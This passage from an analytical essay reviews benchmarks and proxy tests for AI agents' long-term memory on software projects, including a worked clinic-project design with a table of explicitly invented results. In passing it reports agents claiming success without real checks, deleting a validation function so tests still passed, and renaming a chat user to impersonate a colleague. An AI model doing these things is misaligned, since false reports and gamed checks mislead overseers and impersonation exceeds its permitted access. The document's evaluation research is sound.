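Both headline figures include partial credit. The agents passed every test on at most 13.4% of milestones, mostly early ones that depend on few others. The lay summary on the ICML page misstates this as 13% of projects fully completed, which would be much harder to achieve.

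Regressions also lower the score heavily when a milestone has few new tests. Milestones in the Dubbo project have an average of 1.1 required tests and almost 7,000 old ones. An agent that makes its one required test pass but breaks three others scores 0.57. If those three tests are still failing at the next milestone, they apparently count against it again. Some of the fall in scores may come from counting the same mistake many times. This is fair for measuring how healthy the code is, but less so for measuring how often the agent makes mistakes.

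### Errors, lost context or harder tasks

Scores on a chain could fall because early errors accumulate, because the agent loses track of what it did, or because later tasks are harder. The isolated runs largely rule out the last explanation, because they used the same milestones in the same order and scores held up to the end.

There is good evidence that errors accumulate. Deng and colleagues followed every test that began to fail in Opus 4.6's runs until the agent repaired it or the run ended, and inherited failures made up a growing share of the total. The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but they broke old behaviour faster than they fixed it. In *EvoClaw*, a blog post on the same work, Deng and Chen project that Opus 4.6 would level off at around 45% however long the chain. That projection depends on the curve they fitted to seven fairly short chains.

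The design can't separate accumulated errors from lost context, because the isolated runs changed both the code and the context at once.

| | Fresh context | Context kept from earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Official code | Isolated runs | Not run |
| Agent's own code | Not run | Chain runs |

Running a fresh agent on the other agent's code would show how much the retained context helped. The other missing run would show whether a long, compacted context hurts performance even when the code is sound.

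A reviewing model attributed about 57% of error events to faulty logic and the rest to omissions or unnecessary changes. These categories don't show whether the agent forgot something either. If an agent forgets a constraint from the third task and violates it in the ninth, the reviewer could put the error in any of the three.

Still, the retained context seemed to help for a while. In the middle of the chain, agents needed about 83% as many turns as they did for the same milestones in isolation, presumably because they already knew the code. After each compaction, Claude Code read and searched more files, much as agents in other coding benchmarks recover by rereading files on disk.

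Forgotten decisions probably explain little of the fall to 38%, because the researchers wrote the task descriptions so that an agent could complete each milestone without the project's history. A model drafted each description from the finished code. A strong agent then attempted the milestone alone, and human annotators added any conventions it couldn't have worked out. This makes the tasks fair, but an agent shouldn't be able to pass a good memory test without the history. An agent can still forget behaviour that it has to preserve, though running the project's existing tests would often show what it had broken.

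### Newer models on longer chains

Single bug fixes are now close to solved, at least on public code that models may have seen in training, but chains of dependent tasks remain much harder. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a benchmark of isolated fixes, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% as of September.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial request, such as moving a Lua interpreter to the next version of the language, and has a time limit of two to four hours. The agent solves a task only if it passes every step. Of nine recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 18.5% of attempts. Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model.

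The average task has 8.3 steps, so an 18.5% success rate would correspond to about 82% per step if all steps were equally hard, which they clearly aren't. Opus 5.5 solved only 31.9% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but it would have solved 56% if every attempt had the same 18.5% chance. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and bad luck over many steps explains only some of them. Zeng and colleagues report that failing agents often stopped early and claimed success, having checked their work only against their own expectations.

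Some steps deliberately change how earlier versions behaved. For instance, Lua 5.3 introduces whole numbers as a separate type, which alters the results of some calculations. This resembles the clinic team's change of database, except that the agent receives the new specification when it needs it. In the clinic project, it might have heard about the change a month earlier while working on something else.

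Another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, has agents extend programs they wrote from scratch. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of 196 checkpoints by the most lenient standard ("core"), 32% by a stricter one ("iso") and 16% by the strictest. If "iso" leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints, as the name suggests, about half of the solutions that passed "iso" broke something built at an earlier checkpoint.

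### Reusing experience from related tasks

*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the code fixed and varies only what the agent knows about earlier work. The researchers took 1,100 tasks from existing benchmarks and followed the references between issues and pull requests (changes submitted for review) to find 376 related tasks. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.5, attempted the original tasks, and its unfiltered logs served as memory for the related ones. Each related task started from the project's official code, so bugs from the agent's earlier attempts couldn't carry over.

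On a smaller set of 99 related tasks, Sonnet 4.5 got these results:

| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No earlier experience | 26 |
| All the logs, to search as it liked | 26 |
| The log of the related task | 27 |
| All the summaries, to search as it liked | 22 |
| The summary of the related task | 34 |

Each summary is the closing section of a log, so an agent given the right log had the same useful text plus about 25,000 other tokens. It gained one task, compared with eight for an agent given the right summary. When the agent had to choose a summary itself, it found the right one only 36% of the time and did worse than with no memory, achieving −50% of the possible gain by the measure introduced earlier. The best memory tool, Supermemory, solved 30 tasks, which is 50% of the possible gain.

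A difference of eight tasks in 99 could be due to chance. But across all 376 tasks, the right summary raised the score of each of the five models Zhu and colleagues tested by one to five points.

The agent here remembers something closer to an old solution than to a team's reasons. For at least 113 of the related tasks, the project fixed both problems with the same pull request, so a good summary may nearly contain the answer. Pull requests also usually refer to older ones, so some of the "earlier" experience probably comes from later in the project.

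*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on this benchmark. (These are not the Zhang and Song who rebuilt an app with two AI roles.) The system chooses once what every agent on a project should read, instead of searching for each task. It solved 64.6% of tasks, against 59.6% for the best search-based system and 44.4% without memory. These percentages match 64, 59 and 44 out of 99, so its lead over search is only five tasks. This approach could suit the clinic project, since the agent would see the standing decisions without searching for them.

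The harness has to load the file, though. When Zhang and colleagues renamed the rule file from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, Claude Code entirely stopped following three of the nine rules, all of which it had obeyed in all four runs before the change.

### Long tasks that aren't chains

Several benchmarks use much larger tasks but don't link them. *SWE-EVO* (2025) gives the agent the release notes for a new version of a program and lets it divide up the work. Deng and colleagues count an average of 611 changed lines, only slightly more than in one of their own milestones. The benchmark grades the final state of the repository, so an agent that lost half of the release notes in compaction gets the same result as one that misunderstood them.

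In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 very long tasks and name memory use among the abilities that shorter tests neglect. Agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and used 27.2 million tokens per attempt on average, with a maximum of 877 million. Such totals can count the same text again every time the model takes a step. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, over 97% of the tokens were text the model reread from a cache. If the share is similar in SWE-Marathon, an average attempt contains about 800,000 tokens of new text, which could fit in one context window of a million tokens. Testers should report new tokens separately, because only those measure how much the agent has to remember.

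*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,000 scenarios based on generated projects of up to a million tokens. One category simulates several days of development, though the days pass only in the scenario's story. The harness shortens inactive files when the context window is 40% full and older conversation at 60%. At 95%, it keeps only the last two turns of conversation and the current state of the project. Qiu and colleagues found agents remarkably robust to long contexts. However, sessions were limited to 50 turns, the models averaged 10 to 22, and an agent could reopen any file it had lost from its context.

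In their results, agents that explored the code thoroughly understood it better but scored lower on efficiency, with a correlation of −0.42. A test that rewards speed would penalise an agent for stopping to look up an old decision.

### Passing tests without being fit to merge

Most of these benchmarks use automatic tests to decide whether a step is good enough to build on. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how far those tests can be trusted. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs) by five AI models, along with some by humans that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know who had written each one.

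The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, which indicates how much their judgement varies. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They complained of poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and fixes that didn't solve the problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no agent had a chance to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could help a good deal.

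In a chain, later tasks build on any flaw that the tests miss. In one SWE-Milestone task, the agent had to make a program report an error when the command "break" appears outside a loop. It deleted the function that checks for this and suppressed the error throughout. The tests still passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". An advantage of chains over single tasks is that a later milestone that needs the deleted function would expose the problem, but if no later milestone needs that function, the score doesn't reflect the flaw.

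Adding human reviewers would help, but requiring them to accept every step at the first attempt would be too strict. At METR's 68% acceptance rate, even the human changes would pass five reviews in a row only 15% of the time. A more realistic test would let the agent revise each step once after review and report the reviewers' verdicts next to the test results. Snorkel AI (2026) reports two such figures for its benchmark Senior SWE-Bench. The "basic" solve rate, which was 62.1% for Claude Opus 5, only requires the code to behave correctly. The "tasteful" rate also accounts for bloated code and how well a change fits the project's conventions.

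### What the repository leaves out

A repository preserves code and often tickets, but little of what people said to each other. The decision to reject nightly copies produced no commit, so a program like DeepCommit could not turn it into a milestone. DeepCommit collects the discussions attached to issues and pull requests, but it uses them to build the chain. The agent's specification is based on the finished code, so it leaves out most of what people decided against.

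DeepCommit can also separate changes that share a purpose. For one release of scikit-learn, a human annotator read the release notes and grouped the commits by what the developers were trying to do. DeepCommit had also selected 37 of the commits in the group for stability fixes, but it spread them over eight milestones because they touched different parts of the code.

Chains of this kind therefore test whether an agent can keep up with a codebase much more than whether it can keep up with the people on a team. They can show whether the agent preserves what it built and reuses existing code, but they include no promises to keep, no colleagues to consult, and no remarks that become relevant only later.

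A team that has its own chat as well as its repository can also test whether the agent uses what colleagues told it during earlier tasks. Suppose three clinics prefer to phone patients themselves about cancelled slots, so the waiting list should skip them. The tester leaves this rule out of the description of the waiting-list task and has a colleague mention it in the chat several tasks earlier, while the agent is working on reminders. When the agent reaches the waiting-list task, the tester copies its code and runs the task a second time from that copy, with the rule in the description. An automatic test checks whether each version skips those clinics. If only the second one does, the first failed because the agent didn't retain or use what its colleague said, not because of bugs accumulated in earlier tasks.

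## Placing the agent in a simulated workplace

In the third kind of proxy test, the agent works through several simulated days or weeks with colleagues played by language models or people. These colleagues write to the agent, change their minds and carry on working between its sessions. They also answer its questions and change the code, whereas in a coding chain they can only leave remarks in the chat. The tester can then see whether the agent keeps a promise, asks the right person, or notices on Monday what the others decided on Friday.

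### An office that resets after every task

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of this kind. It simulates a small software company with working programs for code, tickets, chat and shared documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the staff, using a profile of each person's role, responsibilities and projects. The agent gets one of 175 tasks, such as filling in a tax form, for which it has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous points.

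The best model in the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. That model dates from 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but some of the errors are still worth testing for. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the person it needed in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match.

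Xu and colleagues infer from the low scores on tasks with chat that models lack communication skills. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the office software seems to have been the bigger obstacle. The model completed 29% of the tasks that needed the chat program, about the same as its overall rate, but only 13% of those that needed the document program, where a welcome pop-up could stop an agent. Nobody measured how well professionals do on the same tasks.

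The company also has no continuous history. As Hua and Lian (2026) point out in *WorkWorlds*, each task creates or resets its own environment, so nothing an agent does in one task can help or mislead it in the next. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the same office to study agents with very large sets of tools.

In newer tests, the simulated company has a history. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) simulates an organisation over six months. The agent isn't told what to do, so it has to find 120 pending tasks in employees' mail, chat, files and records, and then carry them out. Across 17 models, the combined scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked half of the tasks, while the strongest models found most of them but made mistakes later, usually in the business software. The agent starts each day from an empty state, so the test can't show whether it remembers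 the day before.

### Where the construction can go wrong

The simulated date has to agree everywhere the agent can look, including messages, commits, file dates and the computer's clock. If the chat messages are dated June but the clock has advanced only twenty minutes since the project began in March, the agent may realise it is in a test, and a promise to do something "next Thursday" would never fall due.

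The schedule of events determines how long the agent has to remember things. If each decision arrives just before the task that needs it, almost any agent will pass. The test is also too easy if every change matters. ClawMark, a benchmark described below, ties every unannounced change to at least one check, so an agent loses nothing by treating all of them as important, whereas in a real office it should ignore many changes.

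Each simulated colleague needs a private list of what they know, what they want and when they will speak up. The simulated user in *Cowork-Gym* (2026) has a hidden goal and limited knowledge, and the agent sees only the user's messages and changes to shared files. If a backend lead's instructions contain every decision, she may mention one before the agent has had a chance to recall it. If they contain too little, she may contradict what she said in week 2, and the tester will blame the agent for following her original decision.

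Testers also have to choose which documents to give the agent, and handing over only the right ones removes much of what a memory test should measure. Hua and Lian rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from real files and had two experts write eight tasks. Agents received either all the files the employee could see, which numbered in the hundreds, or an expert's selection of typically nine. The selection raised the pass rate from 68.0% to 76.7%, though with only eight tasks, the true average benefit could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. When agents found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the selection helped mainly by saving them the search. It also narrowed the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 from 14 points to 8.

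Agents must also have equal access to the workplace's rules. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments for Memorix, the coding program Aider obeyed five of nine rules in at least three runs out of four when it was given the rule file. When it wasn't given the file, it obeyed only two, both of which the model follows without being told.

Changes made while the agent is away can be announced or silent. A silent change is fair if a careful colleague would look where it appears. For example, it is reasonable to expect an agent to recheck a clinic's opening hours before publishing them, but not to reread every old document each morning.

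At the end of the test, the tester compares the state of the office with the answer key, which is safer than trusting the agent's own account. In AutoBuddy, Chen and colleagues count an email only if it reached the right mailboxes. They also had to exclude up to seven tasks per run because another task had already changed the records. This will happen more often in a project whose tasks are connected, so the key has to allow for what the agent did earlier.

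A check that accepts only one final state can be unfair. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play customers of an airline and a shop. These people considered 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic check successful. (This is not the Zhou who studied outdated memories.)

### ClawMark's overnight changes

*ClawMark* (2026) has 100 tasks from 13 lines of work. Each task lasts two to six simulated working days. Every morning the agent gets a wake-up message, then works with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and spreadsheets. Between days, a script adds emails, moves appointments and rewrites records. On average, it makes nearly half of these changes without notifying the agent. In MEMTRACK, by contrast, the simulated chat and tickets are complete before the agent starts.

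In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage over six days. Partway through, a new rate table silently replaces the old one. On the second day, the agent must not approve or reject the claim, because the fire department's final report hasn't arrived.

Small programs check the state of the office after each day. Each task has about 15 checks, and no model judges the results. The last two columns cover only the 73 tasks that last exactly three days.

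| Model | Score | Tasks fully completed | Score on day 1 | Score on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8 | 14% | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 20% | 80.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 9% | 76.6 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.4 | 7% | 75.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 8% | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.2 | 5% | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0 | 0% | 57.2 | 51.2 |

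Each model ran only once, so the order of the top three could easily change. Six of the seven models did worst on project management, the line of work closest to keeping up with a software team. All seven averaged 35 on it.

Six of the seven models did worse on day 2, when the first outside changes arrive. The paper attributes the drop to those changes, which is plausible, but day 2 also has different work and different checks. The work may have been harder, and only a run with nothing changed overnight could rule that out.

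The breakdown of errors is better evidence. Models failed 56.5% of the checks on silent changes and 53.6% of those on entering results in the right system, compared with 31.6% of all checks. The second kind of failure has little to do with memory, since an agent can work out the correct reserve for a claim and still leave the old figure in the spreadsheet.

ClawMark does little to test long-term memory. Its longest tasks cover six days, and the simulated office shuts down after each task. The agent mainly has to avoid assuming that yesterday's information is still correct, and an agent that reread everything each morning could probably pass without remembering anything.

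### Momento's returning customers

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark in which a customer comes back to the same service assistant. Its 161 tasks depend on earlier sessions, which people role-played. During the test, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plays the customer. Customers change their preferences, contradict themselves, and refer vaguely to things they said before. The assistant can search its history and use tools to make bookings and place orders.

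To pass, the assistant has to leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory answer, and call the right tools in the right order. Gemma 4 31B solved 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48% all three times. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 75% and 45%. So each model had mixed results on about 30% of the tasks, passing in some attempts and failing in others.

The assistants' typical error was to trust old information in the customer's history and skip the lookup that would have confirmed it, most often the membership benefits lookup. On the clinic project, an agent might remember a clinic's opening hours from week 3 and publish them in week 12 without checking. Better recall could make this worse, since an agent with no memory has to look the hours up.

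An assistant fails if it skips such a lookup, even if nothing has changed and the booking is correct. This scoring rule makes sense for detecting a risky habit, but it overstates how often customers would notice a mistake. A test with a single customer also can't show whether an agent knows whose decision counts when two colleagues disagree.

### Hundreds of days in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, have worked together for far longer. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an account by an outside observer, describes how the Village grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours. Each agent has a computer and memory files, and the agents communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They work on each goal, such as running a merchandise shop, for one to three weeks.

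On day 419, in May 2026, the agents' goal was to improve their own memory. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), they independently came up with nearly identical designs, with notes in several tiers and small "guard scripts", presumably to stop them from repeating known mistakes. They also found that a 7,500-character limit on their memory applied only when it needed shortening. The limit is perhaps 1,900 tokens, about a fifth of what the clinic team writes in its chat in a day, so an agent has to be very selective or store the rest elsewhere.

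Agents that share a chat aren't really independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that tiered notes work well. The Village is also far from controlled. It has no list of decisions the agents should have remembered and no copies of the agents running without memory. The number of agents, their hours and their goals also change. A tester can use such runs to find failures worth turning into probes, but not to compare two memory systems.

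### How simulated colleagues differ from people

Xu and colleagues reviewed the 41 tasks that involved simulated coworkers in an early version and found a role-playing error in one conversation. The models could evidently stick to their roles, but the check doesn't show whether they behaved as people would.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 models play the same customers in 165 tasks, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with models. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people.

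Differences between how people and GPT-4o wrote may explain this. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often left something out, and some got angry.

More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and instructions to behave more like a person didn't help in a small trial. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini's score on a 100-point index of resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, because some habits became more realistic and others less so.

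Those were customers, and a software team might be easier to imitate. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied 24 simulators on coding and writing conversations in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They grouped the conversations by how the user behaved, then compared how often each group occurred among real and simulated users. On their scale, where 0 means identical, two sets of real coding conversations were 0.028 apart. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.246 from the real users, nearly nine times as far. The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they asked for and what background they gave, but were further off in tone and in how they moved a conversation along. Combining models with different habits brought the mix closer to real users, so having several models play a team seems sensible.

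Neither study covers colleagues who work together for weeks. I suspect the same habits do more damage in a memory test, where a colleague who puts every detail into each request spares the agent from having to remember them. A simulated product manager might write "Please add the link, which should last 72 hours as we agreed in week 7", whereas a real one would write "can we have the link in there too?" A simulated colleague also never tires of questions, so an agent could ask about the same decision every week and still do well. The tester can write the important requests in advance and count each repeated question as a reminder.

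### Twelve weeks in twelve sessions

A test of this kind for the clinic project might compress twelve weeks into twelve sessions, with four simulated colleagues: the product manager, the backend lead, the security officer and the operations engineer. Each session is set one week after the last and starts with an empty context window. Between sessions, the colleagues have written messages, merged code and made decisions. The agent keeps its memory store and can search the old chat, as any colleague could.

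The script contains 20 decisions, and the team later reverses six of them. Three reversals happen in conversation with the agent, and three happen between its sessions, in a channel it can read. The tester also adds ordinary chat. By the earlier estimate, four people write about 290,000 tokens in twelve weeks, not counting meetings.

Fifteen probes come up in the work from week 4 onwards. *DolphinBench* (2026) has 600 similar tests. In one, a chief executive mentions that they still go to Blue Bottle for coffee when they're out early enough. Later the executive writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup", and the agent has to order from Blue Bottle. The repeated words "out early" make the remark easier to find, so the clinic requests should avoid repeating the wording of earlier remarks.

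| Kind of probe | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A standing decision applies | 4 | A new type of text message, when the team has agreed to send none after 8 p.m. |
| A reversed decision applies | 4 | A link in a text message, after a change in how long links last |
| A colleague assumes the old decision | 2 | "Use the old supplier for this", after the team has dropped it |
| A rejected idea looks attractive | 2 | Login by date of birth, which the team turned down |
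| The agent's own promise falls due | 2 | Removing a temporary switch after the launch in week 9 |
| Only one person may decide | 1 | A clinic's request for a copy of its patients' data |

The first four kinds use 12 of the 20 decisions. The other eight never come up again, so the agent can't assume that everything it hears is part of the test.

In week 2, the security officer decides that links in text messages expire after 24 hours. Between two sessions in week 7, she extends this to 72 hours, because patients who got a message on Friday evening were losing their appointments. The existing code still uses 24 hours. When the product manager asks for a link in the cancellation message in week 10, an agent without memory will probably copy the old number. A script requests a link, moves the clock forward, and checks that the link still works after 48 hours and has expired after 73.

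At each probe, the tester also does the no-memory and evidence-given runs on copies of the office. With ten runs of the whole project, each condition has 150 results. These are invented:

| Kind of probe | No memory | Own memory | Evidence given | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing decision | 12 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| Reversed decision | 8 | 14 | 34 | 40 |
| Colleague assumes the old decision | 2 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
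| Rejected idea | 4 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| Own promise | 0 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| Only one person may decide | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 79 | 129 | 150 |

The agent achieves half of the possible gain overall, but 75% on standing decisions and only 23% on reversed ones. Suppose 13 of its 14 passes on reversed decisions involve the two that changed while it was in the conversation, and only one involves the two that changed while it was away. Then the agent remembers what it hears but doesn't catch up on what it missed. The team could have the harness open the week's chat at the start of every session and rerun the test. Testing the agent by replaying the record and asking questions would have hidden this weakness, because a replay feeds the agent every message.

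Ten runs of one script contain only four different probes of that kind, so one badly worded message could account for much of the result. A second script with new decisions would be more useful than ten more runs of the first. Writing a script is the main expense. Xu and colleagues spent about 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. At that rate, 15 probes would take around 260 hours and cost about $24,000 at the wages assumed for the full trial, compared with $300,000 for one real project. A script could well take longer, because its events have to stay consistent over twelve weeks.

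Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents mainly with simulators and having people complete a smaller set of tests. Here, people could play the four colleagues in two of the ten runs. If each person spends an hour per session, that takes 48 person-hours per run. They would get the same private lists as the models but write every message in their own words, including the requests that contain probes. If the agent passes far fewer probes with people, the simulated colleagues were probably giving it hints.

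## Whether short tests predict performance over months

In the invented results for the clinic project, the agent's memory gave it half of the possible gain over twelve simulated weeks. A team considering that agent would want to know whether the result would hold on a real project. Searches up to November 2026 found no study that compares agents' results on a proxy test with their performance over months of real work. For now, the team has to rely on indirect evidence, extrapolation and its own checks.

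### What a proxy has to show

A proxy test should rank agents in the same order as full trials would, even if the scores differ. If every agent scores 20 points higher in a simulated office than on a real team, the simulation still shows which agent to choose.

Agents should also fail for the same reasons in the proxy as in real projects. Suppose an agent fails the proxy because it can't find old decisions, but fails in real projects because it follows superseded ones. The proxy may still rank agents correctly by luck, but improving the agent's search won't help the team. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measure the reasons for failure by asking each question under three conditions: the agent uses its own search, then a perfect search of what it saved, then the relevant passages from the original history. (This is not the Zhu who studied experience from related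 coding tasks.)

search loss = *S*(perfect search) − *S*(own search)

storage loss = *S*(original passages) − *S*(perfect search)

use loss = 1 − *S*(original passages)

Suppose an agent scores 50% on a short test, 60% when it is handed the relevant information it has stored, and 90% when it is handed all the information it needs. It loses 10 points to poor search, 30 to poor storage and 10 to misusing the information it is given. A tester can repeat the comparison on a sample of real requests to see whether the losses fall in the same proportions.

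The score also has to remain predictive once developers start tuning their agents to the test. An agent that learns to save every rejected idea, because the test always includes questions about them, may be no better at anything else. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study by Shibaev and others in which optimising for one coding benchmark had limited benefits on other evaluations. To check a short test for this problem, a tester could give a developer half of the probes for two weeks. If the score rises by 15 points on that half but by only 2 on the hidden half, most of the improvement is specific to the probes the developer saw.

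*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Dhaval Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging benchmarks by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the test and their ranks on new tasks. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The paper's main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, which had a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. For planning, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, but with so few teams the true value could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. The hidden tasks were short, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't have shown that the test predicts performance over months.

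### The closest comparison with real work

The closest study is about coding skill rather than memory. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of separate programming tasks. Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8 as a control group.

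While the developers had Fable 5, they merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within a week (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also looked at developers who upgraded to newer models, which scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark. After the upgrade, the share of their pull requests that they merged didn't rise, and neither did the number they merged per week.

The measure had little room to improve, though, because these developers already merged about 95% of their requests within a week before upgrading. In a sample from the suspension study, 95% of the requests that Hua checked were merged by their own authors, usually without anyone else's approval. The nightly copy of the clinics' calendars would count as a success by this measure, because somebody merged it. The study is a good reason not to assume that a lead on a benchmark means higher productivity, but it doesn't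 show whether a memory test predicts anything.

Most companies couldn't make the missing comparison between short-test scores and performance over months with the data they have. In the case studies of deployed agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. These teams may have months of results from real work, but they have no short-test scores to compare them with.

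Short tests don't always produce the same rankings. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites benchmark tasks as the sparse requests that real users make. All seven models solved fewer tasks in this form, and one moved from fourth place to second. If the others kept their order, the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.89, but a buyer choosing the top two would choose a different pair. In *DolphinBench*, memory systems ranked differently depending on which agent used them, so a short test's ranking of memory systems may not hold for a different model.

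### From a weekly loss to a whole project

Without a direct comparison, a tester can extrapolate. Suppose a proxy suggests that an agent has the same chance *p* of losing a vital decision in each week of a project. The chance that it gets through *n* weeks unharmed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the risk of harm is 2% a week, 72% of sixteen-week projects finish without harm, compared with only 44% if the risk is 5%. This difference in weekly risk barely shows in a short test, but it can determine whether an agent is usable.

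This also makes the forecast very sensitive to errors in the measured rate. If a tester runs 25 simulations of four weeks each and sees two losses, the estimate is 2% a week, but a true rate from 0.24% to 7% is reasonably compatible with that result. Over sixteen weeks, rates in that range would leave between 31% and 96% of projects unharmed.

The tester also has to define what the rate measures. In the figures above, 2% is the weekly chance of losing at least one vital decision. If a project instead has ten vital decisions from the start, and the agent has an independent 2% chance of losing each one every week, it will keep all ten for sixteen weeks in only 4% of projects. Losing a decision does no harm if no later task needs it, or if a colleague mentions it again before then.

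### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

The idea of a constant rate comes up in a debate about METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's data fitted a very simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If *h* is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

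*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The model predicts that the agent can reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a third that long, and 99% only on tasks about one seventieth that long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord suggested that success falls this way because long tasks consist of many steps, failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

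People didn't fit the model. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where a constant rate would have predicted about 6%. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for agents too, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. As the task goes on, the failure rate stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is less than 1, and rises if *k* is greater than 1. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and to be 0.37 for people.

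*k* greatly affects the forecast for the clinic project. Suppose 92% of runs in a four-week test end without the loss of a vital decision.

| Weekly loss rate | *k* | Unharmed after 4 weeks | Unharmed after 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.6 | 92% | 83% |
| Stays constant | 1 | 92% | 72% |
| Rises | 1.5 | 92% | 51% |

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that METR's curve can't show whether the rate falls within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all projects have a constant 1% chance of harm each week and the other half have a 9% chance. In the first week the average is 5%. By week 16, most of the riskier projects have been harmed, so the average among the unharmed projects is 2.8%, although the rate hasn't changed in any project.

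Agents' results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

Repeated runs can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at the same task should both succeed about as often as a single attempt at tasks twice as long. If both succeed more often than that, the rate probably rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data sets, the results pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer set, the strictest comparison was possible for five strong models, and the results pointed to a rising rate for three of them. But when Zhao used only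 tasks that people had been timed on, the results did not point to a rising rate for any of the ten strong models.

Even the positive results have another explanation, since a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao concludes that testers have to observe the same task at several lengths. That is fairly easy in a simulated workplace, where the tester can copy one project and use the same request to test the same week 2 decision after four weeks in one copy, eight in another and sixteen in a third.

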